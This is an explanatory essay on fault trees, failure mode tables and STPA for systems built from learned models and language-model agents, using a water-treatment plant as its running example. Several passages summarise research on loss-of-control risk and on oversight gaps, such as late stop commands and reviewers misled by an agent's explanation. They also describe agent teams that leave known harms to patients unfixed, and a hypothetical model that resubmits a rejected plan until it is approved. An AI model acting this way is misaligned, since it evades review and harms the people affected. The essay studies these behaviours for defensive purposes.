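*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents a fault tree for driverless freight trains. Each detection module has two channels, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. The train has three such modules and brakes if they disagree. In the worked example, each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses a proportion of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and all three modules miss 0.0016³. With two obstacles or spells of bad images a day, the rate of dangerous misses is 3.4 per ten billion hours, far below the tolerable rate of one per ten million hours.

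The large apparent margin depends almost entirely on the cube, which assumes that the three modules miss objects independently. If just one in a thousand of a module's misses came from a cause that affected all three, the rate would be about 1.3 in ten million hours, which is over the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing the independence of the two channels by comparing the pixels on which each based its decision, and retraining if the two sets of pixels are related. But channels that depend on different pixels could still both miss the same dark object at dusk, so counting their joint misses would be more convincing.

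### What a basic event means for a learned component

A pump's probability of failure reflects wear and chance defects. A trained model that has stopped learning does not wear out, and the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, concludes that the randomness lies in the inputs. The probability of failure is therefore

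the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong.

Language models often sample their outputs at random, so the analyst has to multiply each input's probability by the chance of a wrong output on that input.

A learned component's failure probability depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose that model B makes a mistake on 2 per cent of ordinary nights and 12 per cent of unusual ones, such as holidays and storms. If one night in ten is unusual, its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03, the figure in the tree. In a stormy season when four nights in ten are unusual, the probability doubles to 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.06, although the model has not changed. Analysts should therefore always report a learned component's failure probability together with the mix of inputs to which it applies.

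Pai uses this definition to put a learned component into a fault tree for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network checks images from a forward camera for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if the network detects one. The basic event is that the component fails to confirm a sign that is there. This event represents insufficient performance rather than a hardware fault, which Pai notes is a departure from usual aviation practice.

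The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign on 2 taxi operations in 10,000. Pai works back from this target to a requirement for the network:

1. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses a sign when the network fails on 7 or more.
2. If the network misses a sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the binomial formula gives the probability of 7 or more misses.
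3. That probability reaches the target at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.
4. Checking the network closely enough, to within 1.2 percentage points, takes about 26,400 independent test images.

This turns a target for the whole aircraft into one that a developer can test. The independence assumption is again the weak point, because successive images show the same sign in the same light. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, those signs alone account for 100 misses in 100,000, five times the target.

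### Wrong outputs without a fault

A network can miss a sign even when its software has no bugs and the computer has no defects. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers of this type. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which may lie in the specification or in the performance of a part. At the water works, a specification that omits falling flow is insufficient, and so is the performance of a forecaster that does badly on festival nights.

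In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a wrong output occurs when a triggering condition, such as an unusual input, exposes an insufficiency caused by limits in the training data or the design of the model. An insufficiency can remain harmless for years before an input exposes it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which applies ISO 21448 to automated driving, looks for insufficiencies in both the whole vehicle and its separate elements.

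An ordinary fault tree can include such causes, but an analyst who is used to hardware may not look for them. Component fault and deficiency trees give these causes a separate place. These trees build on component fault trees, in which each component has a small tree with input and output failures, and the analyst connects the trees in the same way as the components. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives an example with two identical processors and one power supply. The analyst draws the processor's tree once and uses it twice. The power supply has its own tree, which connects to both processors, so the model does not treat it as two independent supplies.

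*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens presentation by Zeller, adds two kinds of event, deficiencies and measures, to these small trees. A deficiency is a weakness together with the condition that triggers it, and a measure guards against a failure or a deficiency. A patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives an example in which an OR gate joins a hardware failure to a deficiency of the learning algorithm. An AND gate then joins the result to a measure, the detection of unreliable outputs at run time.

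For model A, the element might look like this:

| Event | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The server corrupts the forecast | failure | 0.001 |
| It is a festival night (0.05) and model A gets it wrong (0.38) | deficiency | 0.019 |
| A monitor for unusual nights does not notice | failed measure | 0.25 |

Without the monitor, the two causes add up to the 0.02 in the water works' tree. If the monitor can catch festival nights but not forecasts corrupted by server faults, the AND gate should combine the monitor's failure with the deficiency alone, which gives 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0058. Applying the gate to both causes would give 0.005, because it would wrongly assume that the monitor also catches server faults.

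Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes for obstacles, using ultrasonic distance sensors and a neural network that detects pedestrians. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. Different experts could draw the trees for different components, and the minimal cut sets showed where protective measures were missing. The analysis contained no probabilities because Zeller knew of no established way to quantify a deficiency. The patent states that analysts can attach probabilities to deficiencies as they do to other basic events, but it does not explain how to obtain them. Pai's sum over inputs is one way to obtain them, if someone can estimate how often the triggering inputs occur.

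### Starting from the parts instead

A fault tree contains only the causes of a top event, which the analyst chooses. Methods that start from the system's parts can find effects that nobody had considered as a top event.

A failure mode table usually scores each way of failing from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk score. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) includes such a table for software that helps doctors choose a treatment. A hardware failure in the learned system scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, mainly because its errors are hard to notice.

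The scores are a rough guide to priorities. In the same example, a doctor's misreading (3 × 10 × 4) and a faulty model output that reaches the doctor (6 × 10 × 2) both score 120, although the faulty output is more common and easier to detect. The table also lists the faulty output twice, as an effect of the model's weakness and as a cause of harm to the patient. A fault tree that starts from the wrong treatment connects the two entries. Stamatelatos and colleagues nevertheless warn against building a fault tree by simply combining failure mode tables. Such tables normally cover one failure at a time, so they can omit combinations.

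A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise from the chemical industry. The team pairs each quantity in the plant, such as coolant, with guide words like "no" or "insufficient" and asks what would happen in each case. The same questions apply to both kinds of link at the water works.

| Guide word | Model A's forecast to model B | Approved setpoint to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| No | Model B guesses the demand | The controller keeps last night's setpoint |
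| More | A quiet night looks busy | The pump adds more chlorine than the flow can dilute |
| Late | Model B has already written the plan | A setpoint for the evening takes effect at night |
| Incorrect | The forecast is for the wrong day | The setpoint belongs to another plant |

An "incorrect" forecast is the hardest to analyze, because a language model can be wrong in too many ways to list. An analyst can at least group the errors into types, such as the wrong day, the wrong unit or an invented event, and trace the effects of each.

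### A fault tree tested on three models and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies fault tree logic to a working chain of language models. Given a chemical, the chain finds its page on the European Chemicals Agency website, takes screenshots and reads off the official hazard statements, such as a warning that the substance is flammable. The paper examines whether the last step would be more reliable if three models read the page and voted.

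The experiment tested three models on nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, with ten runs per substance for each model. A run counted as a failure unless the model's list of hazard statements matched the official record exactly. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with more than one, GPT-5-mini failed on 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 of 69 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 30 of 70.

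#### A voter that can fail

The tree has a voting gate, since two wrong models can outvote one that is right. Analysts often assume that the voter itself never fails, but the voter is only more software. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore gave it a term of its own:

P(system fails) = V + (1 − V) × M,

where V is the probability that the voter fails and M the probability that at least two models fail. However many models the designer adds, the system cannot fail less often than V.

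GPT-5-mini never failed on the harder substances, so M is estimated as the probability that the other two models both fail. If their failures are independent, this is about 7/69 × 30/70, or 4.3 per cent. A voter that fails 5 per cent of the time raises the total failure probability to about 9 per cent. Gemini, the middle model, fails about 10 per cent of the time on its own, so such a voter removes most of the benefit of voting over using Gemini alone.

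#### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Zero failures in 70 runs do not prove a failure rate of zero. A statistician can estimate the probability of failure from test results by starting with a prior, an assumption about the rate before the test. With little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Tunctürk and colleagues used a set of reasonable priors and reported the range of estimates. They then carried the low and high ends of each model's range through the fault tree. The results assume that 80 per cent of requests concern substances with several hazard statements.

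| Arrangement | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated through the tree | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one, so a designer who can tell which model is best may do better to use it alone. The same was true in the study of N-version programming with coding agents, where voting mainly protected operators from choosing a bad program.

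The voted answers were nevertheless better than the tree predicted, with one failure in 70 runs on the harder substances. If the models failed independently, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. This is only weak evidence that they fail on different things, because each model's failures were concentrated in a few substances. Gemini had trouble with one of the seven and Qwen with three, so there was a 4 in 7 probability of no overlap by chance.

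#### How much nine substances can show

Ten runs on acetone provide little evidence about the next chemical. If the 70 runs without a failure were independent, they would support a failure rate below about 4.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Seven independent substances without a failure would support only an upper limit of about 35 per cent at the same confidence level. Tunctürk and colleagues say their intervals are probably too narrow for this reason. When they counted substances instead of runs, the intervals for the vote and for the best model overlapped widely. The substances were not a random sample, and their official classifications may have been in the models' training data.

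The study is therefore better evidence for the method than for any ranking of the models. It shows how to include the voter, the mix of requests and the lack of data in one calculation. Allowing the share of easy substances to range from 5 to 35 per cent, instead of fixing it at 20, widened the interval for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The limited evidence about the models contributed more to the interval's width than the uncertainty about the requests did.

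### Objections to fault trees

#### Failure rates that nobody knows

The German car industry's association advises in a guide to software risk that software has no reliable failure probabilities, so its risk cannot be calculated in most cases (VDA, 2025). Aviation has long taken a similar view, and Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and require a stricter development process instead. Learned components add to the problem because a supplier may update a model overnight.

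This is a good reason to distrust a result such as 52.5 in a million, but many decisions do not need such a precise figure. At the water works, the sensor's cut set is more probable than the other two together as long as the probability of drift is above 0.00005, a twentieth of the assumed value. Even if model C misses 60 per cent of wrong plans, that threshold rises only to 0.0003. Doubling the error rates of both models A and B raises the total only from 52.5 to 55. An operator who knows none of the rates precisely can still conclude that the trip needs its own sensor. Such sensitivity analysis also shows which figures are worth measuring more accurately.

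The cut sets are useful even without numbers. A cut set with a single event means one failure is enough to cause the harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that a cut set of similar events, such as the failure of several identical valves, may have a common cause. By the same reasoning, a cut set in which model B errs and model C misses the error may have a common cause if both run on the same language model.

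NASA's history is a warning against abandoning fault tree analysis because of the numbers it produces. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of returning astronauts safely from the moon. The result discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Until then, NASA relied on failure mode tables and other methods that did not use probabilities.

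#### Loops, timing and partial failures

A standard fault tree cannot contain a loop. If model C returns a plan to model B with comments, a mistake by B can cause a mistake by C, which causes another by B, and the tree would never reach a basic event. The analyst can cut the loop by treating each round as a separate set of events, which works if the number of rounds is limited. The control loop around the dosing pump is harder to treat this way because it corrects the dose every second and has no last round.

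The order of events also matters, and an AND gate cannot express it. If the trip loses power after stopping the pump, nothing happens, but if it loses power before then, the plant has no protection. Dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on the order of events, and they can also model spare parts and components that stop working when another component does. Analysts solve these trees by following the system from one state to the next.

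How long a fault lasts can matter more than how often it begins. The 0.001 for the drifting sensor is the probability that it is wrong on a given night. Suppose it starts to drift once in 1,000 nights on average, but nobody notices until the monthly calibration, 30 nights later. It is then wrong on about 3 per cent of nights, and the probability of its cut set rises from 50 to about 1,500 in a million.

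Basic events also either happen or do not, whereas a forecast can be slightly or badly wrong. An analyst can convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network, which allows a component to have several states and uses tables to store the probability of each result given its causes. Model C's table could give a 0.1 chance of missing a plan that a wrong forecast has spoiled and a 0.6 chance of missing a mistake by model B. The network would then give 10 in a million, which the original tree could give only after the analyst split model C's misses into two events. However, these tables grow quickly, and someone has to find every number in them.

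#### Causes that are missing from the tree

The most serious limitation of a fault tree, which Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge, is that it includes only the causes the analyst considers realistic. VDA describes a similar limitation in failure mode tables, which leave out any software state that nobody has specified or discovered.

In the chemical study, the vote failed only once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement. The fault tree had no event for a missing model, so no amount of data on the three models' error rates would have predicted this failure.

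The fault tree for the water works leaves out the quiet night, when the plan overdosed the water although no component had failed. With the trip's sensor in its new position, a repeat would be harmless unless the trip failed. But if one night in 100 is like that and the trip fails once in 100 calls, this path has a probability of 100 in a million, which is twice that of the drifting sensor and 40 times that of the original tree.

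A fault tree can represent a hazard in which no part fails. Stamatelatos and colleagues define "fault" broadly enough to include a drawbridge that opens correctly on an operator's badly timed command. An analyst could likewise add "high setpoint on a night of falling flow" as a basic event. But the analyst has to think of that event first, and listing the ways parts can fail is unlikely to bring it to mind.

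## Unsafe control actions in chains and in physical control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to find hazards like the one on the quiet night, because the analyst starts from the commands controllers give instead of how parts fail. That night's setpoint of 2.0 mg/L would have been harmless with a steady flow, but the flow was about to fall.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps:

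1. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses they cannot accept, and the analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above the things it controls. Commands point down and feedback points up.
3. For every command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard because a controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
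4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. An aircraft's brake command is necessary after landing and dangerous during takeoff. The context has to be the true state of the system. A controller's mistaken belief about that state is a cause, which belongs in step 4. An entry stays on the list even if there is a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail. A high setpoint before a fall in flow would still be an unsafe control action if the trip's sensor were moved close to the dosing point.

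Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. They cover the ways in which a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which it would be.

### The process model

A controller's process model is its representation of the process it controls. The model includes the present state of the process, how the process responds to commands and sometimes what other controllers are doing. If the model is wrong, the controller can give an unsafe command even though its logic is sound. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes pulse to stop a skid. The measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero, and the brake controller may then stop braking because its model wrongly shows the aircraft as stationary.

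To check whether a controller can have an accurate picture, the analyst writes down the controller's responsibility, the information it needs and the information it receives. The table shows these for the water works as first designed, with both chlorine sensors at the outlet.

| Controller | Responsibility | What it needs to know | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | Reject plans that would make the water unsafe | The flow now and later tonight | The plan and the forecast, but not the present flow |
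| Programmable controller | Hold the chlorine at the setpoint | The chlorine in newly dosed water | The chlorine at the outlet, 5 to 12.5 minutes later |
| Trip | Stop the pump before overdosed water leaves | The chlorine in newly dosed water | The chlorine at the outlet, when the water is already leaving |

The last two rows show the gap that led to the quiet night, before the analyst has examined any commands. However, the gap is easy to find for anyone who already knows about that night, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

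### The setpoint command

For this analysis, the operator adds a second loss, poorly disinfected water reaching customers. The hazard is that water at the outlet contains less than 0.3 mg/L of chlorine. The command is the approved setpoint that model C sends to the programmable controller.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Model C sends no new setpoint when 2.0 mg/L is still in force from a hot day and the flow is about to fall from 100 to 40 litres a second | Overdose |
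| Given | Model C sends 2.0 mg/L on an evening when the flow will fall from 100 to 40 litres a second | Overdose |
| Given | Model C sends 0.5 mg/L when the flow is about to rise from 40 to 100 litres a second | Underdose |
| Wrong time or order | Model C lowers the setpoint from 2.0 to 1.0 mg/L after the flow has fallen, instead of before | Overdose |
| Wrong duration | A setpoint of 2.0 mg/L meant for one afternoon stays in force until the flow falls at night | Overdose |

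An underdose occurs when the flow rises, the reverse of what happens on the quiet night. At a setpoint of 0.5 mg/L and a flow of 40 litres a second, the pump adds 20 milligrams a second. If the flow rises to 100 litres a second while the pump still adds 20 milligrams a second, the newly dosed water contains only 0.2 mg/L, and the controller detects this five minutes later.

The last row overlaps with the first. Leveson and Thomas apply the duration type only to commands that a controller keeps giving, such as pressing a brake. If the analyst treats the setpoint as a single message, the same problem counts as a missing or late replacement.

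An unsafe control action can be restated as a constraint that rules it out. When the flow is going to fall from 100 to 40 litres a second, the setpoint must not exceed 4 × 40 ÷ 100 = 1.6 mg/L. The controller's permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L cannot capture this constraint, because the safe limit changes with the flow.

Step 4 then looks for reasons why 2.0 mg/L might be in force when the flow falls:

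- Model A forecast a busy night, so model C's picture of the night was wrong.
- Model C received the right forecast, but treated low demand only as a reason for more chlorine.
- Model C's instructions cover the range and the reasoning of a plan but do not mention dilution.
- Model C approved a reduction to 1.0 mg/L, but a network fault kept the message from the controller.

A list of failures would probably include the wrong forecast and the network fault, but it could easily leave out the other two cases, in which model C acts in line with its instructions and the forecast.

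The analysis can also find problems with an obvious remedy. Suppose the operator decides to raise the setpoint only after the flow has fallen. Leveson and Thomas count a conventional controller's tuning as part of its process model, because the tuning depends on an assumption about how fast the process responds. If the engineers tuned this controller for the evening, it might add 100 milligrams a second for each mg/L below the setpoint and wait five minutes for the result.

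At night the pump starts at 40 milligrams a second, which gives 1.0 mg/L at a flow of 40 litres a second. When the setpoint rises to 2.0 mg/L, the controller first raises the pump rate to 140 milligrams a second, which brings the newly dosed water to 3.5 mg/L. That water takes 12.5 minutes to reach the outlet. After five minutes the reading has not changed, so the controller raises the rate again, to 240 milligrams a second, which gives 6 mg/L. The analyst would therefore have to check the controller's tuning before recommending the later setpoint.

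### A request from one model to another

The same four questions apply to model B's request that model C review a plan.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Model B changes the setpoint in an approved plan and does not ask for a new review |
| Given | Model B asks for a review but leaves out the forecast fall in flow |
| Given | Model B submits the same wrong plan again after model C has rejected it |
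| Wrong time or order | Model B asks for the review before model A has updated its forecast |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable to a single request |

Some of these entries are useful. If model C misses a wrong plan 10 per cent of the time, independently at each reading, a wrong plan submitted five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent chance of approval. The operator could prevent this by limiting resubmissions, a measure that has no equivalent in the physical loop. But the method was easier to apply to the setpoint.

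#### Who controls whom

Leveson and Thomas associate control with goals, supervision and authority, so the ability to make another party respond is not enough to count as control. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency gets a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it.

By that standard, model C controls model B because it can reject B's plan, and the request is a kind of feedback. But if the operator makes model B a coordinator that can overrule model C or pick another reviewer, model B controls model C. The control arrow in the diagram then points the other way, even though the message may be identical. Two agents that revise each other's work may not have a clear order.

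Leveson and Thomas reply that such mistakes usually matter little. If the analyst labels a command as feedback, step 3 skips it, but step 4 covers missing, late and inadequate feedback. Most of the table would therefore turn up in step 4, including a missing request, a late one and one without the forecast. The repeated submission is easier to overlook, because each copy of the plan is accurate and arrives on time.

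The handbook also allows horizontal arrows for information passed between equals. These may describe the relationship between models B and C better, but the four questions in step 3 apply only to commands. An analyst who drew a whole chain with horizontal arrows would have nothing to examine in that step, so it is safer to treat each request as a command even when the sender's authority is doubtful.

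#### What counts as feedback

After the controller changes the dose, the chlorine reading eventually shows the effect on the water, but model C's "approved" response indicates to model B only that another model accepted the plan. The approval also releases the setpoint to the controller, so the same message is feedback in one loop and a command in another.

Models B and C get no feedback on whether the plan worked unless the operator sends them the night's readings. Without those readings, they could agree on bad plans for months, with no data to show that the plans were failing.

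#### A process model made of text

A conventional controller usually stores the chlorine reading in one place in its memory and overwrites it with each new value. A language model's process model is harder to locate. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, define an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained in training. At the water works, that understanding could include the general effects of chlorine, but the model has to get tonight's flow from its context, the text it reads before it answers.

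Adding new text to a model's context does not erase the old text. Model C's context might contain a flow reading of 100 litres a second taken at six o'clock and one of 40 taken at eleven. Both records are correct, but nothing guarantees that the model will use the later one. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents often add each tool's output to the context, where it can influence all later reasoning. A wrong reading in one message can therefore affect an unrelated decision.

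This makes step 4 less precise, because the analyst can list what the context contained but cannot tell which part the model relied on. The operator can reduce the problem by recording the important facts on a short form, each with a timestamp, and replacing the form before every review. Model C might still misread the form, but the analyst would know what information the model had.

### Applications to AI systems

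In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, an early adaptation of STPA to learned components. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. In a conventional system, the steps of STPA correspond to parts that engineers designed. A neural network that has learned its own control policy has no written control algorithm for the analyst to inspect, so the steps need a new interpretation.

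*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published outline for supervising an AI agent within a company and finds technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the outline did not make explicit. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so this does not show that another careful method would have missed them. The paper also cites an earlier pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have accounted for at least four major incidents. This is encouraging evidence that the method is worth the effort, although the estimate was made after the incidents had happened.

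Barrett and colleagues turned the causes in step 4 into a table of prompts for a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system. The person in control may overestimate what the system can do, fail to notice that an update has changed it, or react too slowly. They tried the table on a fictional intelligence agency that monitors chat messages for bomb threats and found that many of the prompts applied. The table would suit the water works' operator, whose understanding of model A may predate the supplier's last update. It is less suitable for the link between models B and C, because Barrett and colleagues did not cover interactions among several AI agents.

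*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent at a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe control action it identifies is a correct command to stop the agent that comes too late. This can happen without any component breaking, for example if the people in charge recognise the problem but have to wait for a decision procedure, or if the warning is stuck in a queue.

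Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method that checks written descriptions of a system for missing parts of the control structure. The published documents described four control actions without naming who carries them out, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system. The documents named someone who could widen an agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have assigned these roles internally.

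### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Leaving a responsibility unassigned in a team of AI agents can have measurable effects. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

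(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, and the share of sepsis cases caught showed how much weight each program gave to safety.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' share was 59 percentage points lower than the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is or from a test on another task.

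#### What the teams did differently

Srinivasan and colleagues used another language model to check, from the records of each run, whether any agent tested the assembled program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after allowing for these three behaviours. The figures are for the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the plain team, in points | Advantage left | Share explained |
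|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The researchers call the main problem diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check the whole program, and more likely to leave a problem alone if it lay outside their own part. The single agent's advantage fell only from 24.1 to 16.8 points after accounting for testing and discovery, but fell to 3.9 after also accounting for attempted fixes. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to find it, although their estimated contributions depend on the order in which the calculation adds the behaviours.

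The evidence has some weaknesses. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations. The three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently explained part of it only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from one company.

#### The gap in the control structure

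Srinivasan and colleagues explain their results with research on bystanders and organisations, but the results also fit step 2 of STPA. No agent in the plain team was assigned to make the assembled program safe. The manager could read the files but had no tools for editing them. The coders could edit files, but each was assigned only one part. The team had the necessary abilities, but no single agent had responsibility, feedback and authority together.

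The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably solve the problem, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager or holding reviews, including ones focused on safety. Leveson and Thomas warn of the same problem when several controllers act in parallel, because each may assume that another will step in.

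A lead alone was not always enough, giving uneven results on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have worked by making agents' decisions more cautious, and it hardly changed how often they tested or found problems. Even with both, teams using Opus 4.6 were about 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

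The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethical score above the single agent's. With most of the other models, the team's score was closer to the single agent's before the ethics lead was added.

The water works has a similar gap. Each part has its own job, but nobody is responsible for checking what the setpoint will do when the flow changes. The operator could give that task to model C, but C would also need the current flow reading and clear instructions to reject any plan that would break the limit.

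### Compared with a failure mode table

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus others, at a lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

At the water works, the two methods would probably produce overlapping lists. A failure mode table would list a seized pump, and STPA would identify the same pump in step 4 as a reason why a command does not take effect. The table has no natural row for the quiet night. But its row for every part makes it hard to forget a valve, whereas an STPA analyst who starts from a simplified diagram may add the valve late or not at all.

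STPA can also miss causes unrelated to commands. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical closeness or the spread of fire. If the cables of the controller and the trip run through the same duct, one fire can disable both, even though the diagram shows two separate devices.

The AI studies offer few independent comparisons that would help settle how much each method adds. Mylius says that case studies by Rismani and colleagues (2024) showed how unsafe control actions could lead to losses in narrow AI systems, which is evidence that the method can be used there. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and failure mode tables because of the assumptions these methods make, without trying them on the same system. A fair test would give separate teams the same plant and equal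 time, then compare their lists with accidents they had not heard about.

### Other objections

#### No probabilities

STPA is a worst-case method and does not show which of the entries it lists are likely. Mylius replies that numbers can be misleading when harm would be severe and there is little experience with the system. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the public record contained no data on frequency.

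This defence is reasonable for a new kind of AI system but less convincing for the water works, where the operator can count how often the flow falls below 50 litres a second. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking entries by the losses they could cause, but at the water works most entries lead to the same overdose. It is better to find the entries with STPA and then put them into the fault tree, whose cut sets can be used to calculate a probability.

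#### Different analysts find different hazards

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents and reach different hazards. They reply that the method records these judgements so that others can examine them. A reviewer can trace a recorded entry back to a hazard and question it, but can't do this for an entry that nobody wrote down.

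Two analysts working separately can roughly estimate how many unsafe control actions they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one finds 30 and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, so together they have found 36. If they search independently and every unsafe control action is equally easy to find, the total is about 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40, so both have missed about four. Analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true total tends to be higher than this estimate.

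#### Links that are not in the diagram

An engineer has to install a new cable before a pump can receive commands from another controller, but an agent may only need to write a file that another agent reads to influence it. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the manager had a link to each of the eight coders, and the coders had no links to one another. But all nine shared a folder, so information could pass between any of the 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs.

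The handbook treats the diagram as a draft for the analyst to revise, which helps only with links that somebody notices. To guard against unnoticed links, the operator can block any link that is not in the diagram. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* describes ways to do this, such as rules about which data may pass from one tool to another and limits on what each agent can read. These restrictions can rule out a forbidden route, but they also prevent useful exchanges that the designer did not foresee. Comparing the diagram with the agents' message logs every few weeks is a weaker check, but it interferes less with the work.

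#### Slow changes

A control structure can be sound when it is analysed and deteriorate later. Leveson and Thomas include this deterioration among the causes in step 4, but Carlucci and colleagues found it easier to study with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM looks at how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm.

They describe a company that makes more and more exceptions to its permissions, drops alarms that have never caught anything and keeps the same number of reviewers while the code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they loosen control until the same problem can pass every check. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code.

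These patterns come from public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen, although FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. A company can therefore use the study to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common the patterns are.

### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA is repetitive work, which makes it attractive to hand to a language model. If a system has ten controllers with five commands each, analysts must check every command against four types of unsafe control action, or 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations, before they write any loss scenarios. Mylius argues that dividing the analysis into small, traceable tasks makes it easier to give some of them to language models. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and a separate instance to group them. They advise readers to treat the results as candidates, because the models may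 have influenced which scenarios received attention.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits the analysis between the model and a conventional program. The model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For every command, the program then creates a slot for each type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents skipped questions, but only for commands the model has already listed. If the model leaves the trip command out of the control structure, the program creates no slots for it and the analysis still looks complete.

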